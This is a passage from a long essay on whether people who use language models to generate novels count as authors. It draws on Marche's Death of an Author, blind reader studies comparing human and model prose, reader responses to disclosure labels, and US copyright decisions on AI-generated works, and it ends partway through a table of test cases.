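In test case 3, the reverse arrangement, the writer has a much stronger claim to authorship. Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by throwing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, the Chinese book of divination. Chiang tells Erickson that this is creatively acceptable and that a model can serve the same purpose, because both prompt the writer to write. Dick still had to invent and write every scene. A detailed plot from a model would decide more of the story than the coins did, but the writer would still supply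 the middle layer and the prose.

Many readers value premise and plot above prose, and thrillers are the usual example. Chiang doubts that anyone could replace every sentence in a thriller with another of the same meaning and leave the book as entertaining. But translators do something close to this, and thrillers hold up rather well in translation, so he probably overstates how much depends on the exact words. A good translator keeps the timing, which a flat paraphrase would lose. Some of the experts who tried Fabula also saw commercial value in plainer writing. One film director told Mirowski and colleagues that the app had helped turn an idea into a mainstream script "that lots of people would want to watch".

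Suppose the harbour novel's readers want only the pilot, the trawler and the forged log. Then the writer deserves credit for making the part they value most, but their taste doesn't change who wrote the chapters. In film, people in her position get a separate "story by" credit. Copyright law would give her less, because it protects expression, not ideas.

### *Death of an Author*

Software generated about 95% of Stephen Marche's *Death of an Author*, the same share as in the harbour novel. That figure is little help in deciding authorship, because the harbour novelist kept most of her scenes as generated, while Marche reworked almost every passage. He had agreed to the 95% before he began. The head of Pushkin Industries, which published the novella, had asked him for a short, largely computer-generated novel of excellent quality.

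Marche (2023), in *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop*, describes how he used ChatGPT and Sudowrite to produce a 25,000-word murder mystery about a dead writer. He worked out the plot while skating with his daughter and walking with his son, and took copious notes. He then asked ChatGPT for specific blocks of text, such as a Toronto newspaper's report of the murder, and supplied details such as the victim, date and place. He put each block into Sudowrite and told it to make the passage more active or more conversational. When he wanted the style of Raymond Chandler, asking for it directly produced a tepid imitation. He got a better result by asking for the murder scene as Chinese nature poetry, then running it through Sudowrite several times to make it more energetic, then more conversational, and finally more like Hemingway.

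For striking lines he used a third program, Cohere. He asked it for a simile about the smell of coffee, gave it other descriptions of that smell and refreshed the screen until he liked the result, which was "like fog burning off a field". He said the best lines in the book all came from Cohere. Selection gives a writer the most control at the scale of a phrase, but even there he was recognising good lines that he hadn't thought of.

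Marche considers the book his. He told Joanna Penn of The Creative Penn that it was "very much a work of my intentionality" and that no one else could or would have made it. In his essay he credits his elaborate plan and his familiarity with the technology, but above all his knowledge of what good writing looks like. He compares the work to that of a hip-hop producer, who doesn't need to play the drums but does need to know the history of beats and hooks.

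The claim that no one else could have done it is limited evidence of authorship, because a gifted editor can leave a mark on a novel that no other editor would have left, without becoming its author. Marche's long chains of instructions are better evidence, and he is careful about how much credit he claims for them. He first wanted to publish under his own name, reasoning that people credit a photograph to the photographer, not the camera. He then decided the analogy was imprecise and that to say he wrote the book "would be inaccurate as a matter of fact". ChatGPT suggested the book's pen name, Aidan Marchine.

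*Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, a review in Wired, points to places where Marche's control lapsed. The staid academic hero calls his estranged spouse "wifey" and seems not to know one of the most basic facts about an author he has studied for years. Human novelists make such slips too, but these suggest that Marche accepted some details without really deciding on them.

The reviewer nevertheless thinks Marche gave away too much credit, since choosing which outputs to keep is a human decision. The reviewer's own novel, *The Nature Book*, consists entirely of descriptions of nature taken from 300 other novels. The reviewer wrote none of these sentences, but searched thousands of pages for patterns, arranged the pieces into a narrative and said where they came from. The book is a difficult case for anyone who thinks authors must write their own sentences. Authorship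 can therefore come from arranging sentences as well as from writing them, if the arranging is detailed enough.

Marche's later writing complicates his emphasis on taste. He told Penn that he owed his sense of style to a doctorate that required him to read the major works of English literature from the year 900 onwards. In his Guardian essay *I wrote a novel using AI*, he also says that the "sentence-by-sentence work that once trained writers" is disappearing. If that work helped to train his own judgement, people who start with his method may have trouble acquiring the judgement it requires.

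### Prose drawn from other writers' books

The Fabula team took some inspiration from Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", whose library contains every possible book of a certain length, and described the writer as someone who finds a story there. But finding a particular book there takes as much work as writing it, because the only way to single it out is to specify every letter. A model can produce a readable novel from a 600-word outline because it has already learned from existing prose which sequences of words are likely, and it uses this to make the choices the outline leaves open.

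Many authors object that the prose was theirs. The novelist Lionel Shriver, who expects about $3,000 for each of her books covered by Anthropic's settlement with authors, complains that she is assisting in "my own replacement". She imagines a teenager in bed asking a model for the first chapter of a novel in her style. Marche quotes a statement that the Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, made in March 2023, some weeks before its members went on strike. The union said that AI software produces a "regurgitation of what it's fed" and that plagiarism is a feature of the process.

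Chiang supports the charge with his own version of the librarian case, which he describes to Erickson. Someone types an idea into a kiosk, and a librarian behind it finds the closest match in a vast library, changes all the proper nouns, and hands over the text. Chiang says the person who made the request is a plagiarist if she claims to be the author, even if every book in the library is out of copyright and even if she has no idea how the kiosk works. He distinguishes plagiarism, which is passing off someone else's work as one's own, from copyright infringement, which is a legal matter.

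He accepts that a model's output may be less close to its sources than the librarian's, but doesn't think this changes the ethics. He doesn't argue enough for this. The kiosk hands over one person's novel, whereas a typical generated paragraph owes a little to an enormous number of texts and isn't the work of any particular person. The charge is much stronger when the user asks for a named writer's style. Mirowski and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on individual writers' books produced short passages that expert judges found convincing as imitations of those writers.

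Borrowing doesn't always prevent authorship either. Kathy Acker put large parts of Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter* into her novel *Blood and Guts in High School* (1984). As *AI and the Myth of the Author Genius* recounts, her narrator writes a book report that renames Hawthorne's Arthur Dimmesdale "DIMWIT". Acker chose what to take and how to change it, and the joke depends on readers recognising Hawthorne. The harbour novelist doesn't know which books her sentences draw on, so she can't choose or acknowledge her sources. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, holds that developers built these programs on stolen work but still regards AI art as real art, so people who share the grievance about training can disagree about whether the output is art.

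The usual reply is that human writers also learn by reading. Marche told Penn that somebody has already said any sentence he might say, but that it is still his. Chiang answers that a model doesn't learn as a writer does, because it has no intention to communicate and so isn't really using language. The critic Adam Kirsch, quoted in Currier (2026), gives a different reason: people can say things in new ways because they can draw on their experience of reality, which is more fundamental than language. A novelist who has stood on a quay in January can check her sentences against what she remembers. If she described the quay in her prompt, that description would be her contribution.

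Both answers depend on disputed claims about what models are, but the case against calling the prompter an author does not. If a model learned from books exactly as a well-read novelist does, it would not be plagiarizing, but it would be in the novelist's position and the prompter would be the novelist's client. Chiang makes the same distinction when he tells Erickson about a visitor who reads some of the books in the library, has an idea and then writes a book of her own. He says she can call herself an author even if the book is derivative or clichéd.

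## Whether it matters how a book was written if readers cannot tell

The arguments about commissioning and about sentences both concern who made the harbour novel. Someone who buys it to read on a train may not be interested in either argument. If the chapters are good and she can't tell the model's prose from a novelist's, it isn't obvious why it should matter to her who wrote them. Several experiments have tested whether readers can tell, and some novelists no longer base their objections on the quality of the prose.

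### Trained writers against three models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon ran the most carefully designed of these contests for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 a passage, with no deadline. Each writer produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The study covered 50 authors, with three human imitations of each.

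GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same brief as the writers. It contained twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what happens in the passage, drawn from the author's own writing.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. They bought the ebooks, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. They trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving out the passages that the contestants had to imitate.

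The 28 writers also judged the passages, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated general readers from Britain and the United States. Judges saw a human passage and a model's passage side by side, without labels, and picked the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original and picked the passage closer to its style. The table gives the share of judgements that favoured the model, with the odds ratio in brackets.

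| Judges | Prompted, quality | Prompted, style | Fine-tuned, quality | Fine-tuned, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% (0.13) | 29% (0.16) | 58% (1.87) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers | 57% (1.82) | 51% (1.06) | 70% (5.42) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages. A ratio of 8.16 doesn't mean that the trained writers picked the model eight times as often. It divides the odds of choosing the model's passage, 74 to 26, by the odds of choosing the person's, 26 to 74, so it comes out at roughly the square of the ordinary odds, which were a little under three to one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human writers. (The percentages for prompted models are conversions from the published ratios.)

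Trained writers clearly preferred human prose to the output of a prompted model, and fine-tuning reversed this. After fine-tuning, their preference for the model's prose on quality was modest, between about 52% and 63% allowing for the margin of error. General readers leaned towards the model on quality even before fine-tuning, but they hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better. Their agreement was 0.08 for the prompted passages and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

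The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models as AI-generated, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Trained writers tended to reject the prompted passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like. Clichés explained about a sixth of that link, and almost none of it after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models did better than the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors. The amount of text an author had published made almost no difference to how well the model did, so a small body of work probably doesn't explain the one exception.

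In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) returned to the contest with the same 28 writers and a panel of 131 general readers, and decided each pair by majority vote. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the model was prompted, and the model's passage in 62% when it was fine-tuned. Because the design and writers were the same, these figures don't independently confirm the first set. The follow-up is more useful for the reasons people gave.

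General readers praised passages that flowed and were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. The experts wrote more about imagery, the narrator's point of view and what a character notices.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers. Before the interviews, they showed them pairs in which a judge had preferred the model's passage to theirs, and others in which they had preferred the model's passage to a colleague's. One writer was "pretty horrified". Another suspected they had been rewarding mere readability, and a third went back to their own work to ask, "What's the thing that is mine alone?"

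### What the judges were comparing

The human contestants were paid to imitate somebody else's fiction rather than write their own, and one told the interviewers that on some level the task had felt like paid labour. The fine-tuned model had also trained on an author's entire output, while each contestant had twenty samples to study, plus whatever they remembered of the books.

The researchers did not compare the model's writing with the real author's either, because judges might recognise the original or find it online. A reader who prefers a model's imitation of Ottessa Moshfegh to a graduate student's may still prefer Moshfegh's own writing to the model's.

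The brief matters even more for the question of authorship. Chakrabarty and Dhillon print a sample brief that describes a Moshfegh passage in about 190 words, for a response of 250 words. It specifies who telephones whom, what the narrator buys, which images she watches and what she feels about them. That is about three words of plan for every four of prose, whereas the harbour novel had one word of plan for every 150 of prose. The contest therefore tested how well a model can word a scene that a novelist has already worked out, but not whether it can make decisions such as how long the harbourmaster should go on lying.

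All three models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the results for prompted models may be out of date. However, James Yu of Sudowrite thinks general-purpose models have become worse at fiction. In a blind quiz by The New York Times, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI-generated passages, and 54% preferred the AI-generated text.

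### Four fantasy novelists and a demon

*The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) describes a looser test that the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran on his blog. He posted eight stories of about 350 words, all on the theme of a demon. Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron wrote one each, and ChatGPT generated the other four. The four novelists have sold around 15 million books between them.

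About 3,000 people voted on whether the first of eight stories was human, and 1,129 rated the eighth. On average the public got three stories right and three wrong, and couldn't decide on two. They also rated ChatGPT's stories higher on average, and their favourite was one of ChatGPT's. One of the novelists made five guesses and got four wrong. ChatGPT, in a fresh session, was not very good at identifying its own stories.

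Lawrence says he hates these results and repeats that the test wasn't scientifically rigorous. It had only four stories on each side, and the novelists mostly write long series and aren't known for very short fiction. The shared theme also weakened the test. *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a blog post about the test, points out that Hobb's story builds up to the revelation that a girl has summoned a demon. Anyone who had just read seven demon stories would have been expecting it.

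He chose very short fiction because he wanted a length at which the result was in doubt. In a similar test two years earlier, the novelists had done better on the whole. He wrote in August 2025 that human writers would have won every time with novellas of 20,000 words, and that nobody would have learned much.

### From a passage to a whole novel

Chakrabarty and colleagues defend using short passages, arguing that they isolate the voice and quality a writer has to sustain in any longer work. But sustaining them is much of the difficulty. A reader can't tell from 450 words whether a clue planted in chapter 2 pays off in chapter 27, or whether a character is still recognisably the same person by then. Chakrabarty and colleagues also wrote that models could not yet automatically write long narratives while maintaining coherence, quality and plot, but that they eventually would.

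Models have since produced whole books, but there is still little evidence of how good those books are. Shetty and colleagues studied 325 generated books, and the favourable ratings came from people who read five randomly chosen passages from a book and then answered questions about the whole book, including how surprising the ending was. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that the books' length may have made the story hard to follow. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) used the same approach for books in several languages, with two readers for each book, and describes its evaluation as limited.

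*From Personas to Plot* (2026) tested stories of 20 and 100 pages, but language models did most of the judging, and the researchers checked a sample of the models' comments. In September, *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) still described long fiction as challenging for many models, particularly open-source ones, and generated its stories a chapter at a time. None of these studies asked readers to compare a whole human novel with a whole generated one, both unlabelled, and say which was better.

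Longer works may also reveal differences that don't appear in a single sentence. *StoryScope* (2026) looked for narrative habits that distinguish human stories from those of particular models. Human writers were more likely to introduce a character in the middle of dialogue and to hold back revelations until late in the story. Stories by GPT models gave gossip and rumour a larger role, and their narrators tended to look back on events long after they happened. A model fine-tuned on passages of a few hundred words might lose its clichés but keep habits like these.

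Readers often can't tell a short generated passage from a human one, and it is still unclear whether they could with a novel. But models have improved quickly, so an objection that depends on readers noticing the difference is unlikely to last.

### What writing does for the writer

In his keynote, Sanderson says he read the stories in Lawrence's test and couldn't tell Hobb's from the generated ones. He accepts that models may someday write better books than he can. He is concerned about AI's environmental impact and the use of other people's work for training, but he would still object to a model that had neither problem.

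Brandon Sanderson objects to treating a book only as a product. He started his first novel, *White Sand Prime*, at 19, writing longhand in notebooks in Korea. He calls it "truly awful", a mixture of *Dune*, *Les Misérables* and *The Wheel of Time*, and says that anyone in his audience could get a better novel out of a current model. But he didn't write it to sell. He wrote four more manuscripts, gradually learning to plot, handle twists and work with a theme, and then *Elantris*, in which he first emerged as the author he would become. The finished book, he says, is "in a way" a receipt or a diploma for that work. On this view, a model can't be an artist because writing a story doesn't change it, and its user can't become one because the model has done the hard part.

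This is a good reason for a beginner to write her own novel, but it gives the passenger on the train much less reason to care how a book was written. Sanderson's five practice novels matter to the passenger because they helped make *Elantris* good. If a model produced an equally good book without any practice novels, she would enjoy her journey just as much.

A reader who cannot tell how a book was written may still have an indirect reason to care. Sanderson argues that people who haven't struggled through failed books won't have the skill to refine a prompt, and Marche similarly worries about losing sentence-by-sentence work. If they are right, writers who start out with prompts will have poorer judgement, and readers will eventually get poorer books. But this is an argument about quality, and it gets weaker as models need less guidance. Readers who value human novels for their own sake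 have a better reason to worry, since those novels need people who have learned to write them. Sanderson doesn't explain in his keynote why readers should value them that way.

How much someone learns from working on a book also doesn't settle who wrote it. A novelist who learns nothing from writing her twentieth formulaic thriller is still its author, and an editor can learn a great deal from a manuscript without becoming its author.

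Sanderson makes an exception for Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who paints and writes poetry because he wants to grow. If Data were real, Sanderson would applaud him. He therefore objects to makers that are not changed by their own work, and he limits this objection to the language models "operating right now". A model that learned from each novel it wrote would meet part of the objection, although its user would learn no more than the user of a current model does.

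He ends by telling his audience that society decides what counts as art, and that people can refuse manuscripts written by machines. But a reader deciding whether to refuse needs a reason of her own, and the reason he develops most fully applies to writers.

### Judging a book by how it was made

In *Of Course It's Fair to Judge AI Outputs Differently than Human Art* (2026), the American novelist and critic Lincoln Michel argues that a reader who liked a novel can fairly change her mind after learning that a model generated it. He is responding to the view that only the words on the page should count, which he thinks hardly anyone really believes. People think less of a memoir when they find out its events never happened. They are less impressed by a photorealistic painting if it turns out to be a photograph, or by a complicated drum part if somebody programmed it on a computer.

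Even originality depends on facts outside the text. Michel imagines two equally good novels in which a band of fantasy races overthrows a dark lord. A reader will think differently of them if she learns that one came before Tolkien and inspired him, while the other was written to cash in on his success.

These examples show that it can be reasonable to value a work by its origins, but in most of them the admirer was mistaken about the skill involved or whether the story was true, not about whose work it was. The photographer made the photograph, the programmer made the drum part, and the dishonest memoirist may have written every word of the memoir.

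The plagiarised novel in Michel's example is credited to the wrong author, but a reader can only call it plagiarised once she knows that somebody else wrote it. The example therefore relies on a judgement about authorship and can't establish one. The same is true of Michel's remark that passing off AI writing as one's own is a form of plagiarism. He may be right, but he needs an argument like Sanderson's about commissioning or Chiang's about choices to show it. The title of Michel's essay claims only that it is fair to judge the two kinds of work differently, and his examples support that.

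Because a blind test hides where a text came from, it can show whether readers can detect the text's origin but not whether the origin should matter to them. Someone who can't tell a letter by her brother from one by his assistant may still want the letter to be from her brother.

McLennan, in *It's Getting Expensive to Prove You're a Human Artist*, takes the opposite view, that how a thing was made is "rarely the main thing" and that people care about what it does to them. He says early YouTube videos appalled professional videographers, who correctly saw that the craft was poor but misjudged what mattered. His example partly supports Michel, though, because he says audiences liked the shaky camera for looking authentic, and that impression is a belief about how the video was made. His case is stronger for books that people read purely for the plot.

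Michel says the quality of AI art is "largely irrelevant" to him, because life is short and there are already more great books by people than he will ever read. That is a good reason for him to skip generated novels, but it wouldn't persuade a romance reader who finishes several books a day and is running out of the kind she likes.

### The same text with a different label

Michel also says that readers generally don't want to pay $15–30 for a book the author didn't write. He gives no sales figures, but several experiments have tested a related question by keeping a text the same and changing what people believe about it.

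*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated samples of creative writing lower when they believed that a model had written them or helped a person write them. They also found the writing less authentic, which helped to explain the lower ratings. The University of Michigan's business school puts the average drop at 6.2%. The effect is consistent but fairly small, and lower ratings don't show how many people would refuse to buy a novel.

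According to the study's *Online Appendix*, the researchers took an exploratory approach, adjusting their focus as results came in. That is a reasonable way to look for conditions under which the penalty shrinks, though the abstract still describes the penalty as consistent. Raj told PsyPost that the experiments don't measure the quality of AI-generated writing, since every comparison used the same writing sample. Michigan Ross adds that attitudes may change as people get used to AI-generated writing.

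In a smaller study, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people each read one of two stories of about 200 words, labelled as written by a human, labelled as written by AI, or with no author line. The labels made no clear difference to ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or to whether people would recommend the story. The two findings don't really conflict, because groups of about 85 people are probably too small to detect a drop of 6%.

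Todasco and Cesare found that people enjoyed a story more when they thought more effort had gone into it, even if they believed a model had written it. This fits Michel's claim that readers respond to achievement. But effort and authorship don't always go together. A user who spends a year prompting a model and rejecting scenes could truthfully advertise a great deal of effort, while a novelist can write her own story in an afternoon with little effort.

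Some reactions to labels are harder to defend. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial anecdote in many styles. The researchers asked 556 people to evaluate Queneau's passages and versions by GPT-4, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. People favoured whatever they believed a human had written, and they judged the same feature in opposite ways depending on the label. The 13 language models in the study had the same bias, but more strongly.

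Michel's argument covers only some of this. He illustrates it with a joke about non-fat yogurt that turns out to contain fat. The customer is entitled to be annoyed, to stop buying it and to think less of the company, but not to say that it tasted bad all along. Similarly, a reader who learns that a model worded the harbour novel can reasonably stop admiring the writer's ear. But if a sentence she found graceful yesterday now seems clumsy to her, the label is probably affecting her judgement of the prose, and one of her two opinions is wrong.

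### Wanting a person behind the sentences

Readers may also want a novel to be something that one person says to another. One writer Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed said people buy books expecting that "there's another mind at work on the other side". Michel calls art a form of human expression, connection and achievement. Lawrence says he will never read AI fiction for pleasure. He asks why he should take the trouble to read something that "nobody could be bothered to write", a line he borrows from someone he doesn't name.

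This reply supports the authors' case better than the other two because it gives readers a reason to care and ties that reason to who wrote the words. Suppose the best moment in the harbour novel is when the harbourmaster, still lying, straightens a row of tide tables on his desk. A reader whose own father did that sort of thing writes to the novelist to ask how she knew. She can answer if she invented the gesture. But if the model wrote it and she kept it, she can say that she liked it too, but not where it came from or what she meant by it, because she didn't mean anything by it until she read it.

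The person who keeps the gesture communicates something, because she has read the scene and judged it true to life, as someone does when she sends a friend a poem by somebody else. The outline may also be personal. If she chose a daughter coming home for a funeral because she had just been to one, a reader moved by that part of the story is responding to her. Marche could likewise answer a reader's questions about the plot of *Death of an Author*, because he worked it out himself. The complaint that nobody is there goes too far in cases like these. She chose the subject and approved the text, although most of the particular remarks weren't hers.

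Not every reader wants this sort of contact. Many people ask chatbots for stories, knowing that no novelist is writing to them. Ghostwritten novels also sell, and many of their readers must suspect that the celebrity didn't choose the words, though a person still did. The lower authenticity ratings in the experiments by Raj and colleagues suggest that many people want a human writer, but a 6% penalty doesn't suggest that this outweighs everything else they enjoy in a story.

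A reader can also feel addressed when nobody is addressing her. The trained writers who preferred passages from fine-tuned models responded to a voice, and learning where it came from didn't erase that response. Yet one of them remarked that "you want to always be picking the person", an odd wish if a novel's value lies entirely in the reader's experience, since on that view the writers lost nothing. People want to be understood by someone, and the feeling of being understood is a poor substitute once they learn that it was mistaken.

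The six test cases differ greatly for readers who want a person behind the sentences. A novel that a person wrote from a model's plot, as in case 3, gives them what they want, and so does one whose writer used a model to brainstorm or check spelling. Case 5, where the writer reworks a generated draft sentence by sentence, may do so too, if she really decided what each sentence should say. In the harbour novel, only a small part of the wording is the writer's own, and readers cannot tell which part.

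## What copyright law counts as human authorship

If a stranger copied the harbour novel and sold it under another title, the writer's ability to stop this in an American court would depend on how much of the book a person wrote. US copyright protects only expression created by humans, meaning the particular form someone gives to an idea, and not the idea itself. Anyone may write a novel about a harbour pilot who discovers a forged log. The wording of the chapter in which she discovers it is expression, but a model supplied nearly all of that wording.

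### Spirits, cameras and commissions

The US Constitution allows Congress to give "authors" exclusive rights in their "writings", and courts have interpreted "authors" to mean people. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) is the main official account of how this applies to generated text. It cites a federal appeals court's findings that there was no copyright in a monkey's photographs or in messages that believers attributed to spiritual beings, although the compilation of those messages into a book did qualify.

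The human contribution needn't be large. In 1991, the Supreme Court called the required level of creativity "extremely low". It also held that hard work alone earns no protection, so a novelist who spends a year rewording her prompts doesn't earn copyright by that effort alone.

The Supreme Court first considered a machine's part in authorship in 1884, when a company accused of copying a photograph argued that the camera had made it. The judges noted that the photographer had posed the sitter, arranged the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted. Defenders of AI writing who cite photography therefore have a legal precedent, but the photographer won because of choices visible in the picture.

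Sanderson's argument about commissioning also has a legal counterpart. A non-profit organisation conceived a sculpture and asked an artist to make it, and the two later disputed its authorship. The Supreme Court sided with the artist, who had sketched the design and made the sculpture. An appeals court in the same case said that commissioning the sculpture and giving detailed suggestions and directions was not enough for authorship, because these were only ideas.

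By contrast, a person who dictates a work is its author. In a case about a collection of maps, the court held that the man who ordered them was the author because he had directed the printer in such detail that only "simple transcription" remained. Henry James's typists were in the same position as the printer. The legal question about a language model is whether it only transcribes, as the printer did, or creates the work, as the sculptor did.

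### Why prompts alone give too little control

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. Before publishing the report, the Office received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether copyright can cover generated work.

As an example, US Copyright Office staff asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added a long string of instructions about lighting and focus. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood they requested. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, size, pose or expression, so Gemini supplied them, along with a human hand holding the newspaper. When the staff entered the same prompt again, they got a very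 different cat.

The Copyright Office reasons that a prompt conveys an idea and the system determines how to express it. In its view, revising the prompt doesn't change this, because the result of each new attempt is still left to chance. A user who settles on one result has accepted the system's interpretation but hasn't authored it. The Authors Guild had made a similar argument to the Office, comparing repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel.

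Some commenters proposed that a user becomes the author by adopting a result they like. The law professor Daniel Gervais replied that if he walks into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one that fits, he hasn't painted it. The Copyright Office agreed that adoption isn't enough. It also rejected a comparison with Jackson Pollock, who couldn't predict where each drop of paint would land, because Pollock chose the colours, layers and texture and carried out those choices with his own body.

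Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, disagreed about detailed prompts, arguing that a person whose instructions are specific enough for the output to reflect her original conception should count as its author. The Motion Picture Association warned against a permanent rule, because prompts could become so detailed that they supply the substance of the work.

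The variation among the cats is much weaker evidence for the Office's case than the details the prompt left unspecified. Some systems let a user remove most of the variation, and the Office itself says that control matters, not predictability. Even if a model always produced the same 3,000-word chapter from the harbour novel's twelve-word instruction, the user would still not have chosen how long the harbourmaster lies.

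The Office leaves room for a different answer if later systems give users enough control over expression. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, but that alone doesn't give users more control. A model that follows 3,000 words of close instruction would strengthen the user's claim, whereas one that writes a better chapter from the same twelve words supplies more of the expression itself. The Office adds that systems that automatically rewrite prompts may reduce users' control.

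### A person's own text in the output

The rule changes when someone gives the model a finished piece of her own work. The U.S. Copyright Office calls such work an expressive input and says she is the author of whatever part of it remains perceptible in the output. One of its examples is a writer who uploads a first-person story and has the model convert it to the third person.

The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with stems and rosebuds, then had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic image called *Rose Enigma*. The outline of the mask, the position of the features and the placement of the leaves were still visible in the image, and the U.S. Copyright Office registered those elements. It did not register the realistic lips, the lighting or the shadows, which the system had added.

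Another applicant had a program apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to his own photograph. The Office refused registration because he had too little control over the result and his photograph was not clearly visible in it. The two decisions suggest that supplying the starting material isn't enough if the system's changes hide it.

This matters for the version of the harbour novel that began as 60,000 words the writer wrote herself. Her scenes, dialogue and much of her wording may still be recognisable after a model smooths her sentences. *(Hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), a law review article, notes that an applicant for copyright registration must still disclaim the elements the model generated. So she can claim copyright in the harbourmaster's evasions if she wrote them, but not in a new simile that the model added to his dialogue.

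An outline and a draft differ partly in degree. If a writer's outline contains a striking sentence and the model copies it into the novel, that sentence is still the writer's. Several commenters on the Copyright Office's inquiry argued that a text prompt gives little control over a picture because turning words into images requires interpretation. That argument is weaker for fiction, where the prompt and the result are both prose.

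### Editing and arranging what the model wrote

The U.S. Copyright Office says a writer who modifies generated text creatively enough can also hold copyright in what she added, but not in the generated text itself. Programs that let her change only a selected part of an output may give her enough control to qualify, depending on how she uses them. The Office mentions ChatGPT's "canvas", in which a user can edit a passage directly or mark it and say how it should change.

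A person can also qualify as an author by selecting and arranging AI-generated material. In 2023 the Copyright Office considered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with human-written text and images generated by Midjourney. It found that copyright protected the text and the author's selection and arrangement of the images and text, but not the images themselves. Choosing a single output doesn't count as authorship, and the Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements.

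*Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, gives the example of an anthology editor, who may own none of the stories but can hold copyright in the order she chose for them. An obvious order, such as an alphabetical list of names, gets no such protection. A novel assembled from generated scenes falls between these two cases, because the plot dictates some of the order and the writer chooses the rest.

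### Elisa Shupe's novel

The closest precedent for the harbour novel is a registration the Office granted in 2024. Ars Technica's *Author granted copyright over book with AI-generated text* reports that Elisa Shupe, a US Army veteran, used ChatGPT extensively to write her self-published book *AI Machinations*. She applied for registration hoping to overturn the policy that applicants must exclude machine-generated material. The Office turned her down a week later but changed its decision after she appealed.

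Her registration covers less than an author's normally does. According to a Wired report that Currier quotes, it names her as the author only of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence". Reprinting the whole book in the same order would copy her arrangement, but using one generated paragraph in another novel probably wouldn't. The registration doesn't establish how much a copyist would have to reorder to avoid copying her arrangement, and a court might disagree with the Office.

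Shupe was also among those who told the Office how generative AI had helped them create despite their disabilities. The Office replied in its report that copyright remains available when a tool helps disabled people express themselves, but that the distinction between assisting an author and replacing one applies to everyone.

### Thaler and Allen

Two lawsuits have challenged the Office's position, and the better known one concerns a claim that hardly any novelist would make. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that a system he built, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own. The Office refused, a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in 2025.

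The appeals court in Thaler's case held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026. Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI's Authorship Question* explains that this leaves the ruling in place but isn't a decision on the merits, so the justices could still take up the question in another case.

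Thaler told the Copyright Office that a computer had created the picture autonomously, and he lost because, by his own account, he had played no part in making it. The writer of the harbour novel could point to her outline, notes and edits. *Thaler* therefore establishes that a work needs a human author, but it gives little guidance on how much that person must contribute.

Jason Allen's case is much closer to hers. He used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art award at a state fair. After the Office refused to register it, he sued in Colorado in 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that in August 2025 he compared using the program to using a camera. The law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*.

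The U.S. Copyright Office replied on January 16, 2026, in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), and asked the judge to decide the case in its favour without a trial. It argues that Allen is claiming expression that Midjourney created. Law360's history of the case lists no ruling as of January 2026. A win for Allen would considerably weaken the Office's rule on prompts, but a court would still have to ask how much of a particular novel the writer's prompts had determined.

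### The six test cases

People registering a work with the U.S. Copyright Office must disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is de minimis, meaning too small to matter. They must also briefly describe what the human author contributed. The Authors Guild uses the same threshold for its Human Authored mark. The table applies the Office's reasoning because no court has ruled on a novel in each of these positions.

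| Case | What the person can protect | What she must exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model corrects spelling and grammar | The whole text | Nothing |
| 2. Model helps with brainstorming | The whole text | Nothing, if she keeps none of its wording |
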